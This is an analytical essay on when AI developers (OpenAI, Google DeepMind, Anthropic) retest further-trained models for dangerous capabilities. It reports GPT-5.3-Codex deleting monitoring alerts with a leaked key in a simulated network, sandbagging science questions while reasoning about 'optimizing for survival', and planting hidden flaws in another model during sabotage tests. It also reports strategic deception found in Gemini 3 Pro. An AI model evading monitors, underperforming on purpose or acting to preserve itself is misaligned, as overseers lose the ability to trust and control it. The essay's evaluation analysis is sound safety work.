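OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High in hacking because it made too many mistakes. OpenAI reasons that consistency lets an attacker operate at scale and avoid detection. But an attacker who can retry without being noticed needs less consistency, and retrying was cheap in Irregular's December tests. The average cost per success, including failed attempts, was $5.90 for finding and exploiting flaws and $32.80 for network attacks.

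### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High hacking capability. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. The system card compares the model mainly with GPT-5.2-Codex.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
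| Biology | Practical knowledge and fixing lab protocols | Similar | Similar |
| Biology | Virology troubleshooting | Higher | Lower |
| Hacking | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Same | Same |
| Hacking | CVE-Bench, exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Hacking | OpenAI's simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Hacking | Irregular, network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Hacking | Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
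| Hacking | Irregular, avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |
| AI research | Code changes in a large internal project | Similar | Similar |
| AI research | Diagnosing past problems at OpenAI | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Sabotage | Apollo's tests (maximum 1) | 0.66 | 0.88 |

OpenAI uses three hacking tests, which measure whether a model can exploit flaws, work consistently and complete a whole attack. A model that falls short on any of them is unlikely to merit a High rating. Passing all three does not prove that a model merits one, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and the web applications in CVE-Bench are a limited kind of target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer use them to rule out a High rating.

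On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the score rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the rise amounts to about three more successes in 102 runs. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on this test. If OpenAI used the same passing mark for both models, the mark lay between the two scores.

The tests on simulated networks provide stronger evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex completed three scenarios that no earlier model had. In one, it had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and attack the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake. After OpenAI removed it, the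 model failed.

OpenAI keeps adding harder scenarios, so these percentages are comparable only within one system card. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's pass rate fell from 82% in December to 60% in February because the set had grown from 11 to 15 scenarios. A developer that screens successive checkpoints should keep a fixed set of tests alongside the new ones, so that it can tell whether a score fell because the model got weaker or because the tests got harder.

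Irregular's *Model Evaluation* concludes that GPT-5.3-Codex was "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex finished no scenario on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer attacks, because it lost track of its reasoning or did not adapt when an assumption proved wrong. Its gain on network attacks may partly reflect better tools, since Irregular ran it with OpenAI's Codex software but ran the older models with its own software.

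OpenAI's decision was still sensible. Overrating the model meant more monitoring, less capable answers to some risky requests, and identity checks for people who often did high-risk security work. Underrating it could have given attackers a powerful tool with weaker safeguards.

However, OpenAI's launch announcement called the model the first that the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, so it is not a clean example of training in a benign domain. Training to find vulnerabilities would produce roughly this pattern of scores, with gains in hacking and little change in biology or AI research. It is odd that Irregular's score for finding and exploiting flaws did not rise too, although the change of tools makes that result hard to interpret.

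The sabotage result is also hard to reconcile with the results on AI research. Apollo told GPT-5.3-Codex to compromise another AI model, for example by training a hidden flaw into it. In the best of ten attempts, it outperformed human machine-learning practitioners. Such sabotage takes much the same engineering skill as ordinary AI research, yet OpenAI's two AI research tests, one of which has only 20 problems, showed no gain. A developer who relied only on OpenAI's tests would have concluded that nothing had changed in this area.

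Apollo found that the model still rarely deceived anyone without being told to. But it sometimes deliberately answered biology or chemistry questions badly, and in some cases its written reasoning included "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Such sandbagging makes the biology scores less trustworthy, so even a developer who cares only about misuse has a reason to test for it.

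### Ratings carried over from a parent model

OpenAI treated all three Codex models as High in biology because it had already treated GPT-5 that way. Carrying over a High rating is cautious, since the new model gets the same safeguards even if it is slightly weaker. It also saves work, because nobody has to prove again that the model could help a novice.

Carrying over a low rating is much riskier, and the footnote about fine-tuned models permits this. The new model then goes without extra safeguards because its parent model did not need them, even though the training was meant to make it more capable. For the Codex models, OpenAI rightly carried over the High rating in biology and retested the two domains where the previous rating was lower.

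But a model already rated High in biology can improve further without its rating changing. The next level is Critical, which a model could reach by, for instance, being able to help an expert create a new kind of threat. The published biology tests for the Codex models mostly cover troubleshooting and practical knowledge, which matter more for helping novices. A better score on them would not have changed the rating, and a developer can learn little from an unchanged score about how close a model is to Critical. A single coding run is unlikely to make a model Critical in biology, but after several, a developer would need harder tests to be sure.

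OpenAI's first Critical rating for hacking came seven months after its first High rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The framework has no higher level, so a model derived from Astra could become even better at hacking without its rating changing. Repeated tests would still help check whether the safeguards are strong enough.

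### GPT-4.1, a coding model without a system card

By contrast, OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, an earlier coding-oriented model. It released the model to developers in April 2025, a day before it published the second version of its framework. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o, but a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and so would not get a system card.

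Critics included Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing it has done. When the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the model introduced no new ways to interact with it and was not more intelligent than o3, a reasoning model that did have a system card.

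Heidecke's argument is better than a comparison with a competitor's model, because OpenAI had tested o3 against its own thresholds. It is a fair reason to skip in-depth evaluations but a weaker reason to publish no results, since a model that is less capable overall may still be better at one dangerous task. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed two simulated attacks that the newer GPT-5.2 could not. A few automated tests would have shown whether GPT-4.1 had any such strengths, and if OpenAI ran them, it could have published the scores with little effort.

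The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but the episode also shows that OpenAI decides which models count as "frontier". If it judges them by general intelligence, a model that has improved mainly at code can go untested even when its coding gain is large.

### Further training under the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets legal requirements, including the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, but the newer document addresses further training more directly. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI says it will complete a risk assessment and update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model's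 capabilities have changed materially "through further post-training".

This wording is better than "unexpectedly significant" because a math or code run could require a new assessment even if OpenAI expected the gain. But OpenAI still needs grounds for believing that dangerous capabilities have changed, and the document does not define how large a change must be to count as material.

The document also provides for "lighter-touch model evaluations", which could supply those grounds. OpenAI might run them on occasions such as when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the model's risks have changed. Since a release alone can trigger the tests, nobody would have to notice a gain first. But OpenAI says only that it "may" run them "from time to time". Running them on every updated model would remove most of the circularity in its older rule.

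OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will consider an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception makes sense when OpenAI releases models as often as it did in the winter of 2025, because the next report would soon replace the old one, but it makes less sense if the new model is delayed.

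OpenAI tests least for manipulation. In the newer document, it says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Training on math or code is unlikely to affect manipulation much, so it is reasonable to save effort here, but OpenAI would probably discover an unexpected effect only after people started using the model.

### Stricter requirements during training

Since August 2026, OpenAI has focused more on how its models behave during training. After the breach at Hugging Face and the early results from Astra, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs, and began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

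OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This rule would cover a run on only math or code, even if no one had shown that the run made the model more dangerous. OpenAI was still working on the framework for applying it.

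On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company did not attribute the change to coding tasks. But long coding tasks reward persistence, and OpenAI had also attributed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's better hacking scores to endurance. A developer can therefore want persistence for programming but worry that it increases the risks of hacking and loss of control.

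OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different protections at each stage: isolated computers during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and misuse safeguards after release. For a coding run, this means testing the model's behaviour before its first users, often the company's own programmers, give it access to real systems.

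## Google DeepMind's test for a material capability change

Google DeepMind has a separate step for deciding whether an update needs new testing. When a training run ends, staff judge whether the model has changed enough to undermine the earlier decision that its risks were acceptable, and they repeat the full assessment only if it has. They look for the change mainly in general benchmarks, so after training on math alone, the procedure works only if those benchmarks would also reveal a new skill in biology or hacking.

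Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, contains the current rules. Its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and AI research. Version 3.1 added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns whether a model understands its own situation, and can evade basic oversight, well enough to undermine human control.

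### From a finished run to a full assessment

Google gives each new frontier model a full "critical capability assessment" before releasing it outside the company, with a possible exception for small releases to trusted testers. It counts later versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. An update trained further on math would therefore not be a new model, and Google would handle it in these steps:

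1. When the post-training run ends, Google carries out a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints. It considers where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks.
2. Google decides whether the model has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, compared with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment.
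3. If so, Google decides whether the change could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. It may run light versions of its "early warning evaluations", which test for dangerous capabilities, to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.
4. If the change could undermine those reasons, Google carries out another full assessment, using the complete early warning evaluations and other evidence, such as expert judgement.

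The comparison in step 2 is well chosen because a developer that compared each update only with the previous one could approve ten small gains in a row without noticing their combined size.

The framework's glossary is less helpful because its definition is circular. It defines a material capability increase as a new ability or a material gain in performance that Google believes could materially undermine its case for accepting the risk. The only example is an update that reaches a critical level its predecessor had not reached, which is what a full assessment is meant to determine.

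Google gives no number for what counts as a material gain, for its alert thresholds or for the time between regular tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google has followed its own rule without a fixed number, although using one would sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

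The previous version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), required a further risk assessment if a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, although Google could skip any steps where the earlier work was still appropriate. The stated reason for the rule was that such changes could affect the case for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 made that effect a second condition. A large gain in math alone would have met the old condition, but it may not meet both conditions in Version 3.1.

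### An invented math-only update

Suppose Google releases a model after a full assessment and then trains it further on only math. All scores here are invented. The model's score on competition math rises from 60% to 85%, while its scores for general knowledge, coding and following instructions change by less than a point. Its score for finding faults in laboratory procedures would also have risen, from 30% to 42%, but nobody has rerun that test.

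In step 1, the model's origin, size and types of input give no cause for concern, and most of its general scores are flat. In step 2, a gain of 25 points in math should count as a material increase in performance. Staff who looked only at an average could miss it, because a 25-point gain on one of ten equally weighted benchmarks would raise the average by just 2.5 points.

The procedure would probably stop at step 3. Google's reasons for accepting the risk might have been that the model failed to carry out realistic cyber attacks and left crucial details out of its answers about weapons. Getting better at algebra does not obviously undermine either reason, so staff could decide in good faith that a full assessment was unnecessary.

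Discovering the change in biology would then depend on the optional light tests, which might miss it if they only tested recall or had too few questions. With 300 troubleshooting questions, the standard error of the difference between the two versions would be about 4 points, so a rise of 12 points would stand out. With 50 questions, the standard error would be almost 10 points, and staff could easily dismiss the same rise as chance.

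The procedure could also miss a change in behaviour. Its conditions concern capabilities and performance, so a training run that taught the model to exploit weak checks might not meet them. Google partly addresses this by promising periodic misalignment reviews once a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Those reviews may consider the model's propensities, and they cover high-risk uses inside the company. But the rule for repeating a full assessment applies to versions that Google releases externally, and Anthropic's experience with early versions of Mythos Preview shows that problems can arise while only staff have access.

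Google already has the automated benchmarks and could close most of this gap by requiring the light tests in every hazard domain after each substantial post-training run.

### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

A full assessment has to remain valid until the next one, even as Google keeps improving its models. Google therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level and calls the margin a safety buffer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model is below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. Google tests models at fixed intervals and also when it detects a significant jump in capability.

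Google does not publish a formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Let C be the test score that corresponds to the critical level, g the fastest plausible gain per month, and T the number of months between assessments. The alert threshold A should then satisfy

A ≤ C − gT

If the critical level is 80, models gain at most 5 points a month and assessments are four months apart, the alert threshold should be no higher than 60. A model that scores 55 should then stay below the critical level until the next assessment. But if a training run adds 30 points in three weeks, the model passes both the alert threshold and the critical level before its next scheduled assessment. The 20-point buffer only protects against steady progress, so Google depends on the material capability change assessment, and therefore mostly on general benchmarks, to catch a sudden jump.

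Early versions of the policy left less to judgement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind (2024) said this was to give it notice before a model reached a critical level. A math run would rarely multiply effective compute by six, but three months of such runs would have led to new tests regardless of benchmark scores. Version 3.1 has no such figures, and Anthropic has also moved away from fixed intervals.

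An alert threshold is also less informative once a model has crossed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of Google's models to reach the alert threshold for hacking, and several later models have been above it too. Crossing it still means that Google should test more, but Google needs harder tests to find out whether the latest update brought the model closer to the critical level.

If a model crosses an alert threshold but is still far from the critical level, Google may update the threshold. This is sensible when the original test was too easy. But the threshold would be useless if Google updated it every time a model crossed it, so the company should publish its reasons for each change.

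### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the weapons alert

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. It is in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro but explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes additional reinforcement learning that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Google also gave the model a selected set of good solutions to math problems.

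A slower version of Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that this version spent hours on its problems and that Google shared it only with a select group of mathematicians and researchers. The public version was much faster and performed at bronze-medal level.

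Of Google's published cases, Deep Think is the closest to training a frontier model further on math. Google ran a full set of evaluations on it because it saw "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro it had already tested.

| Area | Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Olympiad problems, 2025 | 31.6% | 60.7% |
| Math | AIME 2025 | 88.0% | 99.2% |
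| Programming | LiveCodeBench | 74.2% | 87.6% |
| General | Humanity's Last Exam, difficult questions from many fields | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| Hacking | Autonomous attacks, all difficulty levels | Slightly lower | 89 of 102 |
| Hacking | Key skills, all difficulty levels | Lower | 27 of 48 |
| AI research | RE-Bench, where 1 matches a human-written solution | Similar | 0.96 |
| Biology and chemistry | Three sets of multiple-choice questions | Lower | Higher |
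| Weapons | Alert threshold | Not reached | Reached |

Google judged that Deep Think had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Google could not yet rule out that the model had reached the critical level, so it released Deep Think with extra safeguards, including monitoring for misuse.

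Deep Think's gains in hacking were modest, and outside testers' interim results showed abilities similar to those of earlier models. On RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks, it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on some tasks and worse on others. But it became the first Gemini model to set off the alert in the weapons domain, where math training seemed much less likely to help. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect if a training run mainly improved the skills closest to its subject.

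However, reaching an alert threshold does not show how much a model's capability has increased. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been just below the threshold for weapons, in which case a small gain would have been enough to reach it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already above the threshold for hacking, so Deep Think could not have been the first to reach that one.

The cause is uncertain too. Parallel reasoning uses more computation for each answer, which might have helped with science questions even without new math training. Google did not publish results for the same model with each change made separately. It also asked its experts to compare Deep Think with web searches rather than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their estimates do not measure how much Deep Think added over the older model.

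Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on all three sets of multiple-choice questions, but Google considers that kind of knowledge necessary rather than sufficient for causing harm. Google based its decision mainly on the model's general capabilities and on an exercise in which eight internal and seven external experts explored what an attacker with few resources would need. They estimated that the model gave substantial help with some parts of an attack. This matters for the light tests because automated questions can indicate that a closer look is worthwhile, but they would not have settled whether Deep Think had reached the alert.

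Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which also places Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, below the weapons alert. In September 2025, between the two releases, Google had revised its framework to focus on the additional harm expected in the real world. Because the two models faced different standards, Gemini 3 Pro's result does not mean it knew less than Deep Think, and comparing only their alert status would misrepresent the trend.

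### How well general scores predict dangerous capabilities

Google's procedure assumes that a model that has become dangerous will usually also score higher on general benchmarks. Comparisons across many different models provide good evidence for this. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Models with higher general scores also tended to answer more of WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge correctly. The Frontier Model Forum recommends broad tests for a similar reason.

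Even a strong correlation leaves room for surprises. If two scores have a correlation of r, and the relation between them is linear, the typical error when predicting one from the other is

σ √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the score being predicted. Suppose that hazard scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models and a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. The typical error is then about 6.5 points. Two models with identical general scores could easily differ by that much in biology.

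That calculation also assumes that the new model improved in the same broad way as those in the original comparison, but training only on math does not produce such broad improvement. Training on hard math can lower scores on easier tasks in other subjects, so the overall average could stay flat while some skills improve and others get worse.

In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro improved on earlier models in some hazard domains but not others. It solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It also did better on a test about cloning DNA, but its score for troubleshooting virology experiments was not significantly different from Deep Think's. In a study with 610 participants, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was no more effective at changing people's beliefs and behaviour.

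Gemini 3 Pro improved at hacking more than one might guess from a general score, but not enough to reach the critical level. Google had expected its older challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete attack. The model solved none of them from start to finish.

Google DeepMind reports that the next update, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is based on Gemini 3 Pro, raised the RE-Bench score from 1.04 to 1.27 in Deep Think mode. In one task, it cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. It also succeeded almost every time at three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model could solve consistently. Its best result for manipulation was the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.

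Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better at hacking with Deep Think mode switched on, even with a great deal of computation, and it did considerably worse once Google accounted for cost. The extra reasoning that helps with olympiad problems may be of little use when a model has to run a command, read the result and try something else. Testers therefore can't assume that a model's best setting for math is also its most dangerous setting for hacking.

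Tests within a single domain can also give different results. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first frontier model it had evaluated to outscore every expert on its virology troubleshooting test, but Google placed the model below its alert threshold for weapons. Both results can be right, because Google assesses whether a model would help attackers with low or medium resources cause severe harm, and troubleshooting a virology experiment is only part of causing such harm. But a developer that used virology questions as its only light test would have received a much stronger warning than Google's full assessment produced.

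In most of these examples, a model improved in general but not in every hazard domain. A rule based on general scores would then lead to unnecessary tests, which take time and can produce false alarms but do not leave a danger undetected. It is more worrying if a model's general scores stay flat while a dangerous skill improves. Google's published results contain no clear example of this, but they would be unlikely to show one even if it had happened, because Google may decide not to run the full hazard tests when general scores are flat.

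Google could check its assumption by running the full set of automated hazard tests on some updates that it considers immaterial. If it found no significant gains in, say, thirty such updates, the true rate of missed gains would probably be below 10%, because at a 10% rate there would be only about a 4% chance of finding none (0.9 to the thirtieth power). This assumes that the tests are sensitive enough to detect a gain.

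### Results carried over between versions

Google ran some of the tests for Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier version of the model. It judged that the final version had no material capability change, so it applied the earlier results to that version instead of repeating the tests.

| Area | Tested on the final version | Carried over from an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Multiple-choice questions and limited extra checks | Open-ended questions, expert red-teaming and outside tests |
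| Hacking | Hard challenges | Outside tests |
| Manipulation | Study with human participants | Outside tests |
| AI research | RE-Bench | Outside tests |
| Stealth and situational awareness | No tests reported | Google's own tests and outside tests |

For weapons, this is a sensible way to save effort. Expert red-teaming is slow, and the cheaper tests on the final version gave Google a chance to notice if the model had changed. Google found too little evidence of a change to justify repeating the full evaluation. But it did not publish how much the two versions differed, so outsiders cannot judge how similar they were.

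The case for carrying over results about behaviour is weaker. Outside testers found that the earlier version had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. Training can change such a tendency without changing capability, so similar benchmark scores are little reason to expect similar behaviour.

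Three months later, Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of relying on the same shortcut, even though the update was based on Gemini 3 Pro. It did additional testing for hacking because earlier models had already crossed the alert threshold for that capability. Google published only a short summary of the results. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the release, criticized the lack of detail.

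Google's reporting has since broadened. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. It also covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them, and whether it cheats or oversteps its instructions.

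## Anthropic's move from fixed testing intervals to case-by-case judgement

OpenAI and Google both dropped the fixed testing intervals set by their first frameworks, and Anthropic has moved the same way. In September 2023 it promised new tests every three months, or sooner if a model had grown enough. Under Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, Anthropic still publishes a regular report, but its other duties for an updated model depend mostly on whether it judges the model significantly more capable or riskier than those it has already analysed. This spares testers a lot of repetition but makes a short training run on math easier to overlook, especially if only staff use the resulting model.

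### The first rule and its safety buffer

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own security measures and release precautions. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic would test for signs of the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. If a test showed warning signs before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

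Anthropic wanted the warning to come early, so it aimed for a margin of six times the effective compute between the warning level and the danger level. A model just below the warning level could then increase its effective compute fourfold before its next test and still be short of the danger level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. Training could continue while staff ran the tests.

Version 1.0 also counted a model as level 3 if post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training could make it that dangerous. Many short math runs would cost less than that, so the assessment before the run should already have allowed for their effects. But testers would have had to predict which cheap training would help most in each hazard domain. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the 1% figure and asked testers to match the efforts of realistic attackers and to forecast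 informally how far scores would rise before the next round of testing.

### Why effective compute misses a short run

Because effective compute also counts better methods, it can rise faster than the number of operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its successor uses twice as many, and better methods make each operation worth two of the old ones. The successor's effective compute is

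2 × 2 × 10^26 = 4 × 10^26

This is a fourfold rise, so Version 1.0 would have called for new tests even though the number of operations only doubled.

If the developer instead trained the original model further on math, using 10^24 operations, the total would rise by 1%. Reaching the fourfold mark would take 300 such runs.

Counting operations says little about what the run achieved, and Anthropic intended to infer effective compute from performance. In principle that solves the problem. Suppose that each doubling of pre-training computation adds 5 points to a test score. A gain of *g* points is then equivalent to multiplying the computation by

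2^(g/5)

If the math run adds 12 points in coding and 2 in biology, those gains correspond to factors of 5.3 and 1.3. The average gain of 7 points corresponds to a factor of 2.6, which is too small to require new tests, even though the coding gain alone would have used up most of a sixfold buffer. Whether the run counts as a large change therefore depends on which tests the developer averages.

Anthropic never had a measure like this for post-training. Version 1.0 suggested tracking how well a model predicts text, which reinforcement learning on math may not improve. In Version 2.0, Anthropic planned to track performance on a weighted mix of relevant data, such as coding and science, but only during pre-training. It said it had no metric for the gains from fine-tuning and similar methods, so it measured those in calendar time, which was therefore the part of the rule that mattered for a math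 run.

### The longer interval and the dispute over it

Version 2.0 split testing into a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. In the first, staff would decide whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky domains amounted to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

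Anthropic doubled the interval because testing every three months had led teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late because staff were improving elicitation. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer.

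These are good reasons to test less often. Anthropic wanted to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month. At that pace, quarterly assessments would occupy the testers for a third of the year. Half-yearly assessments would occupy them for a sixth, leaving more time to build better tests.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the new rule was weaker than it looked. Anthropic had promised to carry out preliminary assessments "routinely" without defining the word, and the post called for an explicit commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that the policy already included this commitment.

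The critic replied that if "routinely" meant every two months, staff might check a model 5.5 months after its last comprehensive assessment, find that six months had not passed, and not check again until 7.5 months. By then, the month that Anthropic ideally allowed for completing the new assessment would be over. The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, and mainly wanted a promise that outsiders could check. The critic was right about the wording, and one extra sentence in the policy would have fixed it.

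Their disagreement about elicitation matters more. Anthropic had said there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. The post disputed this and quoted an earlier Anthropic report on Claude 3, which said that testers had probably "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. The employee conceded that the under-elicitation was significant, but said the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across them.

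That was a reasonable defence in 2024, but it gets weaker as models approach the thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic was saying that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* had called a six-month interval fine for the time being, but argued that once models were closer to being dangerous, a developer should test the final version before release. It acknowledged that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests.

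### What an interval catches and what judgement catches

A fixed interval protects against unexpected gains, because staff test the model on schedule even if they are sure that a math run could not have affected its biology capabilities. It also protects against the temptation to decide that a promising model needs no more tests. A deadline makes it possible to identify late testing, as when Anthropic was three days late, and outsiders can check for delays, at least if the company publishes its dates.

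The drawback of fixed intervals is that they don't depend on how much a model has changed. Testers repeat a full assessment even after a quarter with little change, while a large gain just after a test can go unexamined until the next one. If a sudden gain is equally likely at any time, the average wait is half the interval, which is six weeks under Version 1.0 and three months under Version 2.0. OpenAI released all three of its Codex models within three months, so a developer working at that speed could release and replace a model between two half-yearly tests.

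Testing can start much sooner under case-by-case judgement than at fixed intervals. If a coding run produces a surprising exploit, staff can start testing that afternoon, and they can skip biology tests if they have good evidence that the model's abilities in biology haven't changed. But the people who decide whether to look for that evidence usually work for the company that wants to release the model.

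### What Version 3.4 requires

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the July 2026 version no longer mentions effective compute as a reason to test. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Each report must include capability and behaviour evaluations, Anthropic's safeguards, and its estimate of the remaining risk. Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

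Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations:

- It publicly releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

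These are deadlines for publishing analyses, and the policy has no separate timetable for running tests. Anthropic may well test much more often, as it did while training Mythos Preview, but the policy does not require it to. The 30 days begin only once Anthropic has determined that the risk is greater, so they never begin if nobody examines an updated model.

The "significantly more capable" standard creates another difficulty, because Anthropic compares the new model with all the models it has analysed. As in OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1, a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at one dangerous task could get no separate analysis and be covered only in the next Risk Report.

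A bad result also has less definite consequences than before. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to pause if a model reached the next level before the precautions were ready. Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if one company pauses while less careful ones continue, so it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

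### Hacking drops out of the required domains

The hazard domains have changed along with the timing.

| Domain | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tests for biology under development | Capability threshold, also covering nuclear and radiological weapons | Analysis required |
| Hacking | Named as a misuse risk, with tests to follow | Continuing assessment, no threshold | Not on the list |
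| AI research | Suggested for a later level | Capability threshold | Analysis required |
| Loss of control | Tests of self-replication | Early check using software tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | Analysis of misalignment in high-stakes settings required |

In Version 2.0, Anthropic set no threshold for hacking because it was unclear what level would be dangerous and how far the same skills would help defenders. It promised specialised tests either before or after release. Version 3.4 requires Risk Reports to cover at least the three domains marked "required" in the table, which do not include hacking or manipulation. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to make commitments about them.

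Hacking is the dangerous skill most likely to improve when a developer trains a model on code, so its omission from the policy is strange. Anthropic has revised the policy since announcing Mythos Preview but still has not added hacking. The company says that the policy focuses on catastrophic risks and that separate documents deal with wider legal requirements. It still tests for hacking, but under this policy, better hacking alone is not a reason for a new analysis of an internal model.

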